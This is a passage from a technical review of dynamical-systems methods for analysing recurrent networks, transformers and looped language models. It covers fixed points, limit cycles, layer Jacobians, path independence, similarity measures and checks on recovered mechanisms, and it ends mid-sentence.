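| | Slow points | Limit cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct r for a delay of T | π²/(4T²) | 1/(2T) |
| Critical learning rate if R = T | 9.1/T⁴ | 0.042/T² |
| Critical learning rate if T is much longer than R | 24R/T⁵ | 0.25R/T³ |
| Exponent measured in trained networks | 4.05 ± 0.10 | 2.72 ± 0.07 |

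When the response is as long as the delay, doubling both reduces the critical learning rate 16-fold for slow points but only 4-fold for limit cycles. The two critical rates are equal when T is about 15. The rate is higher for slow points below that value and higher for limit cycles above it.

The two exponents measured in full networks on the two-cue task fall within their predicted ranges of 4 to 5 and 2 to 3. This agreement is surprising because the predictions depend on which quantity training adjusts. If gradient descent changed the logarithm of r instead of r itself, the critical learning rate for R = T would not depend on T in either model. The models make the measured scaling plausible, but they do not explain why training a network with many weights should behave like adjusting r directly.

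Kurtkaya and colleagues used more than 65,000 of their networks to map the results over delay and learning rate, and found three regions, or phases. Slow points and limit cycles both occur when the delay is short and the learning rate is low, and slow points are more common at short delays. With a longer delay or a higher learning rate, only limit cycles remain. Beyond a second boundary, the networks do not learn the task. The researchers plot how often each mechanism arose at each setting. A single overall share would mean little, because it would depend on which delays and learning rates they tested.

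When the network also had to keep its outputs at zero for 50 milliseconds after answering, slow-point solutions disappeared and only oscillating ones remained. In a control task that required no memory, the exponent fell to 0.38, so the steep scaling comes from the delay. The mechanism can also change during training. In one small network, a line of slow points formed, curved and eventually became a limit cycle.

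The researchers identified the mechanisms automatically, using the fact that sustained oscillations have little power at low frequencies. This method is practical for tens of thousands of networks, but a slowly fading oscillation could look like a limit cycle for a while, so some networks may be misclassified.

The phase map shows which delays a network can learn, but not how long a trained network remembers. Each network learned one delay and times its own answer, so running it for longer does not make it wait longer. It should answer at the usual time, and if it uses a limit cycle, it may answer again one period later. Measuring how long the memory of the cue survives would require a task with a separate signal that prompts the answer, like the second stimulus in Ghazizadeh and Ching's experiment.

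## Applying the methods to transformers and looped language models

The forecasts for recurrent networks rely on a map that stays the same at every step. An ordinary transformer has no such map, because each token passes through layers with different weights, and during text generation the model keeps a growing record of past tokens that it uses to process later ones. An analyst therefore has to choose what counts as a step before looking for fixed points.

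### What can count as a step

| One step | The state | What the analyst loses |
|---|---|---|
| A layer | The vectors of all tokens at that depth | A constant map and a long run |
| A generated token | The whole text so far | A state of fixed size that can recur |
| One pass through a looped block | The vectors of all tokens after that pass | The link between steps and input symbols |

With the layer as the step, the update is

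h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + f_ℓ(h_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the state that enters layer ℓ and f_ℓ is what the layer adds to it. The function f_ℓ differs from layer to layer, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged will generally change in the next. The run is also short. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* puts it at between 6 and about 100 layers, and argues that long-run notions such as attractors need finite-time replacements.

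Eigenvalues of separate layers also can't be combined as they can for repeated steps of one map. Suppose one layer turns a deviation (a, b) into (0.5a + 4b, 0.5b), and the next turns it into (0.5a, 4a + 0.5b). Both maps have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so deviations would shrink to zero if either layer were applied repeatedly. But when the two layers alternate, deviations in one direction grow about 16.5-fold with each pair of layers.

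If each generated token counts as one step, the weights stay the same, but the state is the whole text, which gets longer with each token and so never returns to an earlier value. A model stuck repeating a phrase appears to be on a limit cycle, but only its most recent tokens repeat. Dynamical theory can still predict the sampling temperature at which the model is likely to escape the repetition. Let Δ be the gap between the model's score for the token that continues the repetition and its score for the best alternative. At temperature T, which controls how random the choice of token is, the chance of escaping at any one token is roughly e^(−Δ/T), so an escape within N tokens becomes likely once T reaches about Δ/ln N. If Δ is 5, this temperature is about 1.09 for 100 tokens and 0.54 for 10,000.

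*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports that escapes in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia follow this exponential law. The gap grows at first as the repetition continues, then levels off, and the required temperature falls like 1/ln N. This predicts how text gets stuck in longer runs, but it doesn't reveal the algorithm that produces the text.

A looped transformer applies the same block repeatedly. With the input text held constant, this again iterates a single map, so fixed points, Jacobians and limit cycles have their usual meaning.

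### Complex eigenvalues in ordinary layers

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, treated each layer as one step of a dynamical system. They computed exact Jacobians for every layer of three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, on 1,000 text samples. They then averaged each layer's Jacobians over the samples and found the eigenvalues of the average. About 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs in every layer of every model. They conclude that trained transformers route information through rotating modes at every depth.

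As with recurrent networks, this figure needs a comparison with a random matrix. A d-by-d Gaussian matrix has on average about √(2d/π) real eigenvalues. The vectors in Llama and OLMo have 4,096 components, and a random matrix of that size would have about 51 real eigenvalues, leaving about 98.8% complex. For Gemma, with 2,560 components, the share is 98.4%. The skip connection, which adds the old vector to the layer's output, doesn't change this count because adding the identity matrix only shifts every eigenvalue by 1. The 98% is therefore about what a random matrix would give, and it is not evidence that the models learned to rotate their vectors during training.

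The study includes an untrained control, OLMo with its initial random weights. Fernando and Guitchounts use it to test other properties of the Jacobians, but they give no random baseline for the 98%. The control was essential for one of those other properties, because even in the untrained network, groups of units with correlated activity explained more of the Jacobian than random groups did in all 32 layers. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore recommend that similar studies always report an untrained baseline.

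Counting complex pairs also ignores how far each one rotates. The pair 0.99 ± 0.01i counts the same as a pair that makes a quarter turn per layer, but over 32 identical layers it would turn a deviation by only about 18 degrees. In untrained OLMo, nearly all the eigenvalues beyond the first layer lie close to 1, so their rotations are small. Training spreads the eigenvalues out, and the count does not measure this change.

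Averaging the Jacobians can create rotation that is absent from every individual Jacobian. Suppose a layer's Jacobian maps (a, b) to (2b, 0) for one text and to (0, −2a) for another. Both maps have only zero eigenvalues, but their average maps (a, b) to (b, −a), a quarter turn. Computing the eigenvalues of each Jacobian separately would avoid this problem, though they would need the same random baseline.

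A more basic limit is that Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token's vector through each layer without the tokens before it. Attention over a single token always gives that token a weight of 1, so the Jacobians describe how a layer transforms one vector but not how it combines information from different positions. A sequence model must combine this information to compute anything about a sequence.

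### What the eigenvalues leave out

The study's other measurements say more, because they come with better controls. They concern how far each Jacobian is from being *normal*. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues alone determine how much it can stretch a deviation. The two layers in the example above are far from normal, which is how they can amplify a deviation together despite their small eigenvalues. One measure of the departure from normality is

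δ = √(‖J‖² − Σ|λ|²) / ‖J‖

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. It is 0 for a normal matrix and about 0.98 for each layer in the example.

In Llama, δ falls from 0.91 in an early layer to 0.47 in a late one. The early layer is further from normal than a large Gaussian random matrix, which has a δ of about 0.71. A high δ is evidence of uneven stretching. Fernando and Guitchounts describe such layers as dominated by rotation, but a pure rotation is a normal matrix and has a δ of 0.

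They also tested whether late layers look more symmetric merely because the skip connection dominates there. When they subtracted its contribution, the symmetry largely disappeared, and the size of the remainder relative to the whole Jacobian fell from 96% in early layers to 52% in late ones. They say this rules out the skip connection as the explanation, but both results seem to support that explanation.

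Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers shows what happens over the whole depth. The effective rank of the product is roughly the number of directions that share most of the stretching. It is 6.7 out of 4,096 directions for all 32 layers of Llama, and 5.9 for Gemma. In OLMo it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training made the bottleneck roughly eight times narrower.

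Fernando and Guitchounts showed that eigenvalues can't explain this by splitting each Jacobian into a part that carries the eigenvalues and a part that makes it non-normal, then changing only the non-normal part. Removing it raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, and doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. OLMo and Gemma responded similarly, while the untrained network hardly changed. Replacing the non-normal part of Llama's Jacobians with random numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216, so the rank depends on the learned arrangement of that part as well as its size.

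The researchers made these changes to the product of linear approximations. They did not run the altered layers on text to see whether the predictions got worse. The bottleneck shows that small changes to a token's vector can influence the final state mainly along a few directions. We can't tell from it what those directions represent or what rule the model follows in using them.

### Fixed points in looped language models

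Huginn-0125 is a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers prepare the text, a block of four layers runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. The state starts as random numbers, and the model feeds the prepared text into the block on every pass, a design called *input injection*. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained the model without requiring the state to settle.

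They then followed the states of selected tokens, using the state after 128 loops as an approximate limit. Many states converged to a point. Others moved in orbits, including the state for the token "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. The state for the word "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction. Starting from different random states gave the same kinds of movement. Based on a few examples, Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could help with arithmetic and that a drift could count loops. Testing these ideas would require removing the orbit or the drift and seeing whether the answer changes.

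Orbits and drifts are rare. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, classified the behaviour of every token in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens did not settle. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots, the share rose to 0.14%, and 2.8% of the problems contained at least one such token. A model made by adding a loop to an existing Llama model had almost no such tokens.

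The exact shares depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. They count a token as settled if at least 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with its last state. An orbit that stays within about 18 degrees of the last state therefore counts as a fixed point, so small orbits could be more common than reported.

For their main analysis, they compared four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems: Huginn, the looped Llama, Parcae 770M and Ouro 1.4B. They measured the distance between the state after each loop and the state after 128 loops. The distance quickly became small in the first three models, but Ouro's state kept drifting. Ouro loops its entire stack of 24 layers, has no input injection, and was trained with only four loops.

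The distance to the 128th state must reach zero at loop 128 whether or not the state has settled, so the shape of the distance curve matters. A steady drift gives a straight line down to zero, and convergence gives a steep early drop. Ouro's steps also shrink to a low level, but a small latest step doesn't reliably show that the state has settled, because shrinking steps can still add up. If the step at loop r had length 1/r, the state would travel a further 2.3 units between loops 128 and 1,280.

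In the models that settle, the state after each layer of the block converges to its own fixed value. For example, if a block applies h → 0.5h + 1 and then h → 0.5h, the whole block is h → 0.25h + 0.5, which has a fixed point at about 0.67. Once the state reaches that point, each pass takes it from 0.67 to 1.33 and back. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic trajectory and prove that it occurs in any block that reaches a fixed point. The state is the same after every complete pass, so the trajectory is not a limit cycle of the looped map.

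They also prove that when a layer's input settles, its attention pattern settles too. Once both have settled, further loops repeat the same operations on the same vectors, so the answer no longer changes.

A looped model can have a stable fixed point before any training, so convergence by itself reveals little about the algorithm it later learns. Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised 12-layer models. With input injection, the state settled under most arrangements of the normalisation steps, though not under Ouro's. Without it, no arrangement was stable.

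### The spectral radius and extra loops

Blayney and colleagues partly explain the role of input injection by writing the looped update as

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e)

Here x_t is the state after t loops, e is the injected text, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything nonlinear, including attention. Without injection, A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is 1. In trained models, the measured spectral radius of A was 0.24 for Huginn and 0.48, 0.45 and 0.52 for looped versions of Llama, TinyLlama and OLMo-2. If A acted alone, deviations would fade with a time constant of 0.7 to 1.5 loops.

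These numbers describe A, not the full Jacobian, which also includes the derivative of R. That derivative can change whether a point is stable. In the map h → 0.25h + tanh(2h), the linear coefficient is 0.25, but the slope at 0 is 2.25, so 0 is unstable and the state ends up at about 1.32 or −1.32 depending on where it starts. In the map h → 1.5h − tanh(h), the linear coefficient is above 1, but 0 is stable because the slope there is 0.5. As Blayney and colleagues point out, the equation doesn't hold for Huginn, because Huginn normalises its state in every layer.

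This radius can also be low before any training. Random matrix theory gives a radius of about 0.82 for an injection matrix with a standard random initialisation (the Xavier scheme). The measurements therefore show that these models were in the stable range after training, but not that training made them stable.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the radius matters. Blayney and colleagues replaced A with a single number ρ in a 140-million-parameter version of Parcae and trained separate models with ρ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. During training, the number of loops varied randomly around a mean of 8 and never exceeded 16. They tested the models with up to 128 loops.

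With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and the model's text predictions got worse beyond the trained number of loops. Its layers' attention patterns also drifted away from those at loop 16. With lower values of ρ, state size and prediction quality stayed about the same. Since the models differed in little besides ρ, this is good evidence that the carry-over from loop to loop caused the failure.

A rough calculation shows why the difference is so sharp. If the rest of the block added the same vector c in every loop, the state would approach c/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, it would be within about 1% of this limit after 16 loops, so the next 112 would barely change it. With ρ = 1, it would grow from 16c to 128c, eight times the largest value in training. This resembles Mamba-2's failures on long texts, which were caused by states that had not occurred in training.

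The same calculation suggests that a radius below 1 is not always enough. With ρ = 0.99, the state would eventually converge to 100c, but it would still grow from about 15c at loop 16 to 72c at loop 128. If so, a safe model needs a time constant that is short compared with the number of training loops. The experiment doesn't test this because it had no fixed setting between 0.75 and 1.

All these results, including the experiment with ρ, concern running more loops on the same text, not length generalisation. A longer text adds vectors to the state and changes the map that the block applies, so a stable fixed point for a short problem doesn't imply that a longer problem has one, let alone a correct one.

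Evidence from larger models is mixed on whether extra loops improve performance. Blayney and colleagues cite published benchmarks in which Huginn's performance stays constant or improves beyond its trained depth, while Ouro's declines. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that performance typically peaks at a particular number of loops and then falls sharply. Architecture could explain the disagreement, since Ouro lacks the input injection that stabilises Huginn.

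Long-run behaviour is also less relevant to some of the newest models. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with up to 20 billion parameters that apply each layer just twice before moving on to the next, partly because N loops multiply the training computation by about N. With only two applications per layer, the model may never get near a fixed point of the layer's map.

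### Whether convergence helps with larger problems

Mazes and bit strings can be used to test models on larger inputs with more loops. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, trained looped networks and equilibrium models, which search directly for a fixed point, on small problems and tested them on larger ones. In one task, the network had to give the running parity of a string, with 32 bits in training and other lengths in testing. In another, it had to mark the route through a maze, with training mazes of 9 by 9 pixels.

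Their hypothesis concerns *path independence*, meaning that for a given input the state reaches the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts. The rule x → (x + 1)/2 is path independent because it always leads to 1, whereas the result of x → x + 1 depends on the starting value and the number of steps. The long-run behaviour can also be a limit cycle, as long as every starting state leads to it.

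To measure path independence, researchers run a model on two problems from the usual starting state, then run it on each problem again from the other's final state. The score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new solutions. Models with higher scores did better on harder problems when run for many more iterations than in training. Path-independent models generally kept improving with extra iterations, while path-dependent ones got worse beyond the number used in training.

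Anil and colleagues also changed path independence directly. On the parity task, starting from random states or varying the number of iterations during training raised both the path-independence score and accuracy on harder problems. A penalty that discouraged matching solutions lowered both. These results support a causal link between path independence and accuracy, although random starts and varied iteration counts could also improve accuracy in other ways, such as by exposing the network to more states.

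The score doesn't always match the definition, because cosine similarity compares only directions. Two runs of x → x + 1 from different positive numbers always have a similarity of 1, although this is the paper's own example of path dependence. Conversely, in the one-unit network that alternates between 0.957 and −0.957, two runs that start on opposite sides of 0 reach the same cycle but always have opposite signs, so their similarity is −1.

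Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, examined whether the kind of convergence matters. They compared DT-Net, a looped network by Bansal and colleagues, with PI-Net, an equilibrium model by Anil and colleagues. Each network had 0.78 million parameters and had trained only on 9 × 9 mazes in which exactly one route joins any two points.

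Knutson and colleagues ran 100 mazes of each size for 3,400 iterations and used the last 400 states to classify the long-run behaviour. Their topological method counts the separate clusters and the loops that these states form. One cluster without a loop means a fixed point, and two clusters without loops mean that the state alternates between two points.

PI-Net always reached a fixed point. DT-Net did so in 15 of the 100 smallest mazes and in none of the larger ones. On at least 95 mazes of each size from 29 × 29 up, DT-Net ended in a two-point cycle, and on most of the rest it alternated between two loops. DT-Net still solved every test maze up to 99 × 99 when it had 3,000 iterations, while PI-Net became less accurate above 59 × 59. PI-Net's accuracy was the same after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations, so it had apparently settled on wrong answers for the mazes it failed.

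Reaching a fixed point therefore did not predict success. A cycle can be harmless if the output layer gives the same answer at every state on it. For instance, if the alternating one-unit network outputs h², its output is 0.92 at both states. The cycle still matters for deciding when to stop, because a rule that waits for the state to stop changing would never stop a network in a two-point cycle. Geiping and colleagues instead stop Huginn when its predicted probabilities for the next token hardly change between loops, and a cycle with a constant output would meet that condition.

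A fixed-point search also misses two-point cycles, unless the analyst applies the map twice per step, so that both states become fixed points.

The maze results are consistent with the path-independence hypothesis, which allows limit cycles. Path independence makes extra iterations safe, but the results also show that it doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a network can reach the same wrong answer from every starting point.

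Knutson and colleagues learned more about DT-Net by comparing it with *dead-end filling*, a known algorithm that repeatedly closes every open cell with only one open neighbour, except the start and the end. In a maze without closed circuits, only the route remains. Each round shortens every dead-end branch by one cell, so larger mazes with longer branches need more rounds. The algorithm fails on mazes that contain a circuit, because each cell on the circuit has at least two open neighbours and stays open.

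DT-Net failed in the same way, leaving circuits in its answers. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without circuits, its output matched dead-end filling's 98.8% of the time. Agreement on mazes without circuits is weak evidence, because any network that solves them gives the same output. The matching errors on mazes with circuits are much stronger evidence, because few other methods would make them.

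DT-Net stops matching dead-end filling when the start is not at a dead end. Dead-end filling still solves such mazes, but DT-Net's accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and more iterations did not help. Making the maze larger hardly changed the failure rate. DT-Net therefore only approximates dead-end filling, and testing it on larger mazes of the original kind would not have revealed the difference.

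Adding mazes with circuits to the training data raised overall accuracy considerably, even when circuits were rare. But the retrained networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could no longer match the networks' answers to any algorithm they knew.

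## Checking that the recovered mechanism is the one the model uses

The comparison of DT-Net with dead-end filling shows that a description can match a model on a huge number of inputs and still be wrong about how the model works. Four checks make this mistake less likely. The easiest is to retrain the model from other random seeds and repeat the analysis. The second is to run the reduced description on the task in place of the model, which requires a description complete enough to run. The third is to change the identified part of the hidden state, which takes more thought because the analyst has to know which part to change and when. The most demanding is to use the mechanism to predict a number before measuring it, since few descriptions are precise enough to give one.

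### Repeating the analysis over random seeds

The dynamics found in one trained network may depend on its starting weights. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied how much the dynamics vary by training 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-channel flip-flop, the sine-wave task, and a task in which the network adds up one of two noisy signals and ignores the other. For each task, they combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 seeds.

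One study compared the shapes traced by networks' hidden states by finding the linear transformations that made two networks' states correlate best. It also turned each flip-flop network's fixed points into a graph by starting the network 100 times just beside each point and recording where it went. The shapes differed systematically between architectures, but the graphs were very similar.

Three copies of the one-unit network, one for each bit, show roughly what such a graph contains. Each copy has three fixed points, so the combined system has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Eight of these are attractors, twelve have one unstable direction, six have two, and one has three. The example network in the study also had eight attractors, along with saddles that had one, two or three unstable directions.

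The graphs can only be compared if they have the same number of points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded every network whose number differed from the most common one. This removed fewer than 10% of the networks, but the discarded networks are the ones most likely to work differently. On the integration task, plain RNNs stored the total along a single direction with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks spread it over many directions.

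Comparing shapes can also suggest a similarity that training did not produce. In one example from the integration task, two untrained networks correlated better with a trained tanh network than a trained ReLU network did.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variety. Their simplest case is a network of two units whose state has to get from (1, 0) to (0, 1) by time 10. They trained 10,000 of these from random weights and found several kinds of solution. In one, the state comes to rest near the target. In another, it is on a limit cycle that passes close to the target. In a third, it passes through the target and then decays to zero. All three do the task, but they behave differently after time 10.

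They then trained 400 plain RNNs on each of three larger tasks. In one task, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It must then wait for the same interval again and produce a "Go" pulse. Some networks use the same path through the state space for both waits. Ready starts the state along a path that ends in a Go pulse, and Set moves it back to an earlier point on that path. If Set comes too late, these networks produce Go without it. Other networks use a separate region for each wait, and in one example the state circles on a limit cycle until Set arrives. These differences don't affect the output at the training intervals.

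To count the solutions, Turner and colleagues compressed each network into a graph. They ran the network for long periods with and without task inputs, and merged states that had the same output and the same past and future under those inputs. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. How often a graph occurred depended on the architecture, since the most common graph among GRUs never occurred among the plain RNNs.

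The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Turner and colleagues also trained networks to add up one of two signals, and found that these networks differed only in degree, as the universality result would suggest. They conjecture that tasks like the flip-flop constrain the network more because it must give an informative output at every step, whereas their own tasks require one only at the end of a trial. They also tested networks outside the training range, where hidden differences are easier to see. Neither study varied the output requirement within one task, which would test the conjecture directly.

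### Different dynamics behind identical accuracy

Looped transformers show the same variety. In *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, Kim (2026) trained fifteen tiny ones, each with a state of 16 numbers, to decide whether a piece of evidence h is positive or negative. On some trials the evidence disappears partway through, so the network has to hold its decision. Kim varied the share of such trials and the random seed across the networks. All fifteen had an accuracy of 1.000 on new trials.

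Kim then classified the networks by what happens to the fixed point for one decision as evidence for the opposite decision grows. The last column gives the results for ten seeds at a single setting, where every network again had perfect accuracy.

| Class | Fixed point of the opposed decision | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Fold | Meets a saddle, and both disappear | 5 |
| Neimark–Sacker | Remains but becomes unstable, and nearby states circle around it | 1 |
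| Rigid | Remains stable over the whole range of evidence tested | 1 |
| Monostable | Does not exist, because the network has only one stable state | 3 |

A fold occurs when a real eigenvalue reaches 1, as in the one-unit network at an input of 0.533. At a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, a complex pair of eigenvalues reaches an absolute value of 1, so deviations start to grow while rotating. In a rigid network, a state at the wrong decision stays there even under the strongest opposing evidence tested.

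The seed affected a network's class more than the training data did. Different seeds gave different classes at every share of interrupted trials, whereas changing that share for a given seed changed the class only twice in the whole sweep. Eight of the ten networks were already in their final class after 250 training steps, although the loss later fell by a further factor of 4 to 24.

A fixed-point search run without evidence input would find two stable decision states in fold, Neimark–Sacker and rigid networks alike. The differences appear only as the evidence grows, so networks can share their fixed points at rest, as in the universality study, and still behave differently under strong inputs. The amount of rotation in the Jacobian at rest also overlapped between fold and Neimark–Sacker networks, so it did not separate the classes either.

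Two of the four classes turned up only once in ten runs, so they could easily have been absent from a smaller sample. If a mechanism arises in one run out of ten, there is a 35% chance that it won't appear in ten runs, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Most of the interventions and replays described so far concern one or a few networks, so they can establish a mechanism for those networks but not for networks trained on the task in general.

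### Measuring similarity with a single number

Comparing graphs by hand doesn't scale to thousands of networks, and it fails when the numbers of fixed points differ. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives one number for any pair of systems. For each system, the analyst takes a list of measurements of the state and fits a matrix that turns the measurements at one step into those at the next. This is the kind of matrix that Naiman and Azencot fitted to a sentiment network. If F and G are the matrices for two systems, their distance is

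d(F, G) = minimum over Q of ‖G − QFQ⁻¹‖

where Q ranges over all rotations and reflections. A distance of zero means that some rotation or reflection turns one matrix into the other.

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, compare this with a stricter idea of sameness. Two systems with update maps f and g are *conjugate* if there is a one-to-one relabelling of states, k, such that

k(f(x)) = g(k(x))

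for every state x. In other words, taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. They show that DSA can fail to recognise conjugate systems and can also match systems that are not conjugate.

Changing the units of one variable is enough to reproduce the missed matches. For example, suppose a system turns (a, b) into (0.5a + b, 0.25b). If b is measured in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times larger, and the same system turns (a, b) into (0.5a + 0.1b, 0.25b). No rotation can turn one matrix into the other, because rotations preserve the sum of squared entries, which is 1.31 for the first matrix and 0.32 for the second. The distance between them is therefore at least 0.58.

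False matches are harder to construct, and Godara and colleagues build theirs from Bernoulli shifts. The state of such a system is an endless sequence of independent random symbols, and each step moves one place along the sequence. One system might use coin flips and another die rolls. If the list of measurements is complete, the two systems' linear descriptions match exactly under a generalised rotation. But the systems are not conjugate, because a die roll carries more information than a coin flip.

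Their alternative method allows only alignments that come from an actual relabelling of states. It recognised conjugate pairs that DSA missed in tests on the logistic map, a simple equation that can settle or become chaotic depending on one parameter. In every test, though, they gave the method a family of relabellings that included the right one, and nobody knows which family to search when comparing two trained networks.

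DSA results also depend on things other than what a network has learned. In *Identifying task-specific dynamics in recurrent neural networks using Dynamical Similarity Analysis*, Ghalambor, Fakharian and colleagues (2024) applied DSA to five architectures on six tasks. Most pairs of tasks already had clearly separable dynamics before training because their inputs differed. Training made some pairs easier to separate and others harder. A DSA comparison therefore needs untrained networks as a baseline.

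Even an exact relabelling of one network's states as another's (a conjugacy) would not show whether the two follow the same algorithm, because it ignores their outputs. For example, two six-state cycles are conjugate even if one network uses its cycle to output whether a count is even and the other to output whether it is divisible by three.

### Replacing the state by a formula

A replay tests a description more directly than a similarity score does. The replays described earlier, such as those by Sussillo and Barak, approximated how the state moves. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, instead replace the state itself. In their first example, an encoder GRU compresses a list of one to six letters into a single vector, and a decoder GRU writes the reversed list from that vector. They trained ten copies of this pair, and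 all ten reversed new lists perfectly.

Their hypothesis is that the vector E is a sum over the letters in the list:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a vector for a letter, and each r is a vector for a position. The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, a table of every component of f multiplied by every component of r. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. In the simplest case, a letter is a single number (A = 1, B = 2 and so on), and the two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then "BD" becomes (2, 4) and "DB" becomes (4, 2). Adding the letters without their positions would give 6 for both strings.

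The researchers fitted the letter vectors, the position vectors, W and b to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the encoder's vectors. They then removed the encoder, used the formula to calculate E for lists not used in the fitting, and gave E to the original decoder. An answer counted as correct only if the whole output list was right.

The result depended on how the formula described positions. Counting positions from both ends at once gave at least 99.98% correct answers in all ten copies. Counting from the right did nearly as well, while counting from the left did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start with the last letter. A formula that ignored positions failed. The test also worked on three other architectures, including transformers, and on two other tasks, copying a list and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With positions counted from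 both ends, the average was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other.

This formula is too constrained to fit just any set of vectors. If it counts positions from the left, for instance, the vector for QMZ minus the vector for QS plus the vector for VS must equal the vector for VMZ. The number of fitted parameters doesn't explain its success either, because a version that identifies each position by the neighbouring letters did worse despite having 729 position vectors instead of 21.

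McCoy and colleagues point out that success shows the formula contains everything the decoder needs, but not that the network represents everything in the formula. A formula that counts from both ends also succeeds when the network counts from only one, because counting from one end is a special case of counting from both. The formula also describes only the finished vector, not how the encoder builds it step by step, so on its own it is not an algorithm for the update map.

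The best-fitting version of the formula can't predict what happens on longer lists. It labels each position by the number of letters before it and after it, and these two numbers add up to at most five in a list of up to six letters. In a list of seven they always add up to six, so the formula has no vector for any of the seven positions. The version that counts from the right is almost as accurate for the reversal network, and it would lack a vector for only one of the seven.

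### When an excellent replay has the wrong mechanism

A replay is also less convincing if the analyst fitted the description to a small part of the system. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, built two networks that add up an input over time. One is a line attractor, with a single eigenvalue tuned to 1. The other is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passes its signal to the next and none sustains itself.

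They recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five internal dimensions to the recordings. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both looked like line attractors. The usual score for a line attractor is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two longest time constants, and researchers have taken a score above 1 to indicate one. Both models scored above 6, so activity along the slowest direction took more than 64 times as long to decay as activity along the next. For the chain, this slow direction was an artefact of the fit.

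A chain of 100 units illustrates the error. Suppose that each unit passes its value to the next at every step, the last unit's value disappears, and the output is the sum of all units. A pulse of 1 into the first unit gives an output of 1 for 100 steps and then 0. All the eigenvalues of the chain are 0. Someone who recorded only the output for the first 50 steps would see a constant value, fit the map h → h with an eigenvalue of 1, and conclude that the memory lasts forever. This map fits the recording perfectly but predicts an output of 1 after 150 steps, when the true output is 0.

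Qian and colleagues explain that a model with few internal dimensions can't contain a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only through a large eigenvalue. The problem did not arise when the connections in the original network were symmetric. In nonlinear networks, partial recording could also give the model fixed points and limit cycles that the original network did not have.

Recording every neuron in a brain is impossible, and the missing neurons can lead an analyst to infer the wrong mechanism. This mistake is avoidable in an artificial network, where the analyst can read every unit and compute the Jacobian from the weights. It could still affect analyses that fit new dynamics to a few main directions of the hidden state, especially when the network is strongly non-normal, as many transformer layers are.

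Several 2026 studies of fitted models support the same caution. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tests whether models trained on current and voltage can recover the hidden variables of a classic nerve-cell model, and concludes that recovering those variables does not prove the mechanism is right. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which uses a simulated zebrafish with known wiring, an unconstrained model relied on recurrent connections that did not match the simulated circuit. When the researchers pushed the model into an extreme state and let it relax, it oscillated, although the simulated fish did not. A model that was given the wiring but not the connection strengths recovered the right interactions.

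Intervening on a system can help to fit a model as well as to test it. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) reports that using more interventions, varying their strength and timing them irregularly all improved the recovery of hidden states in simulated point and line attractors. The fitted model's accuracy when it ran freely was a better indicator of successful recovery than its accuracy in reconstructing the recorded data.

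### Intervening on one oscillating direction

In trained networks, researchers can intervene on exactly the coordinate that the analysis has identified. In the hidden Markov study, for example, silencing a few trigger neurons stopped the switching. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, ran a more quantitative test on the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM) and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), two looped models that solve puzzles such as Sudoku. Near a correct solution, the state of both models oscillates as it approaches a fixed point. FPRM's state jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other at nearly every step, while HRM's state spirals in slowly, typically turning by about 4 degrees per step.

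They split the state's deviation from the fixed point into the oscillating part u and the rest, e. In the linear approximation these follow

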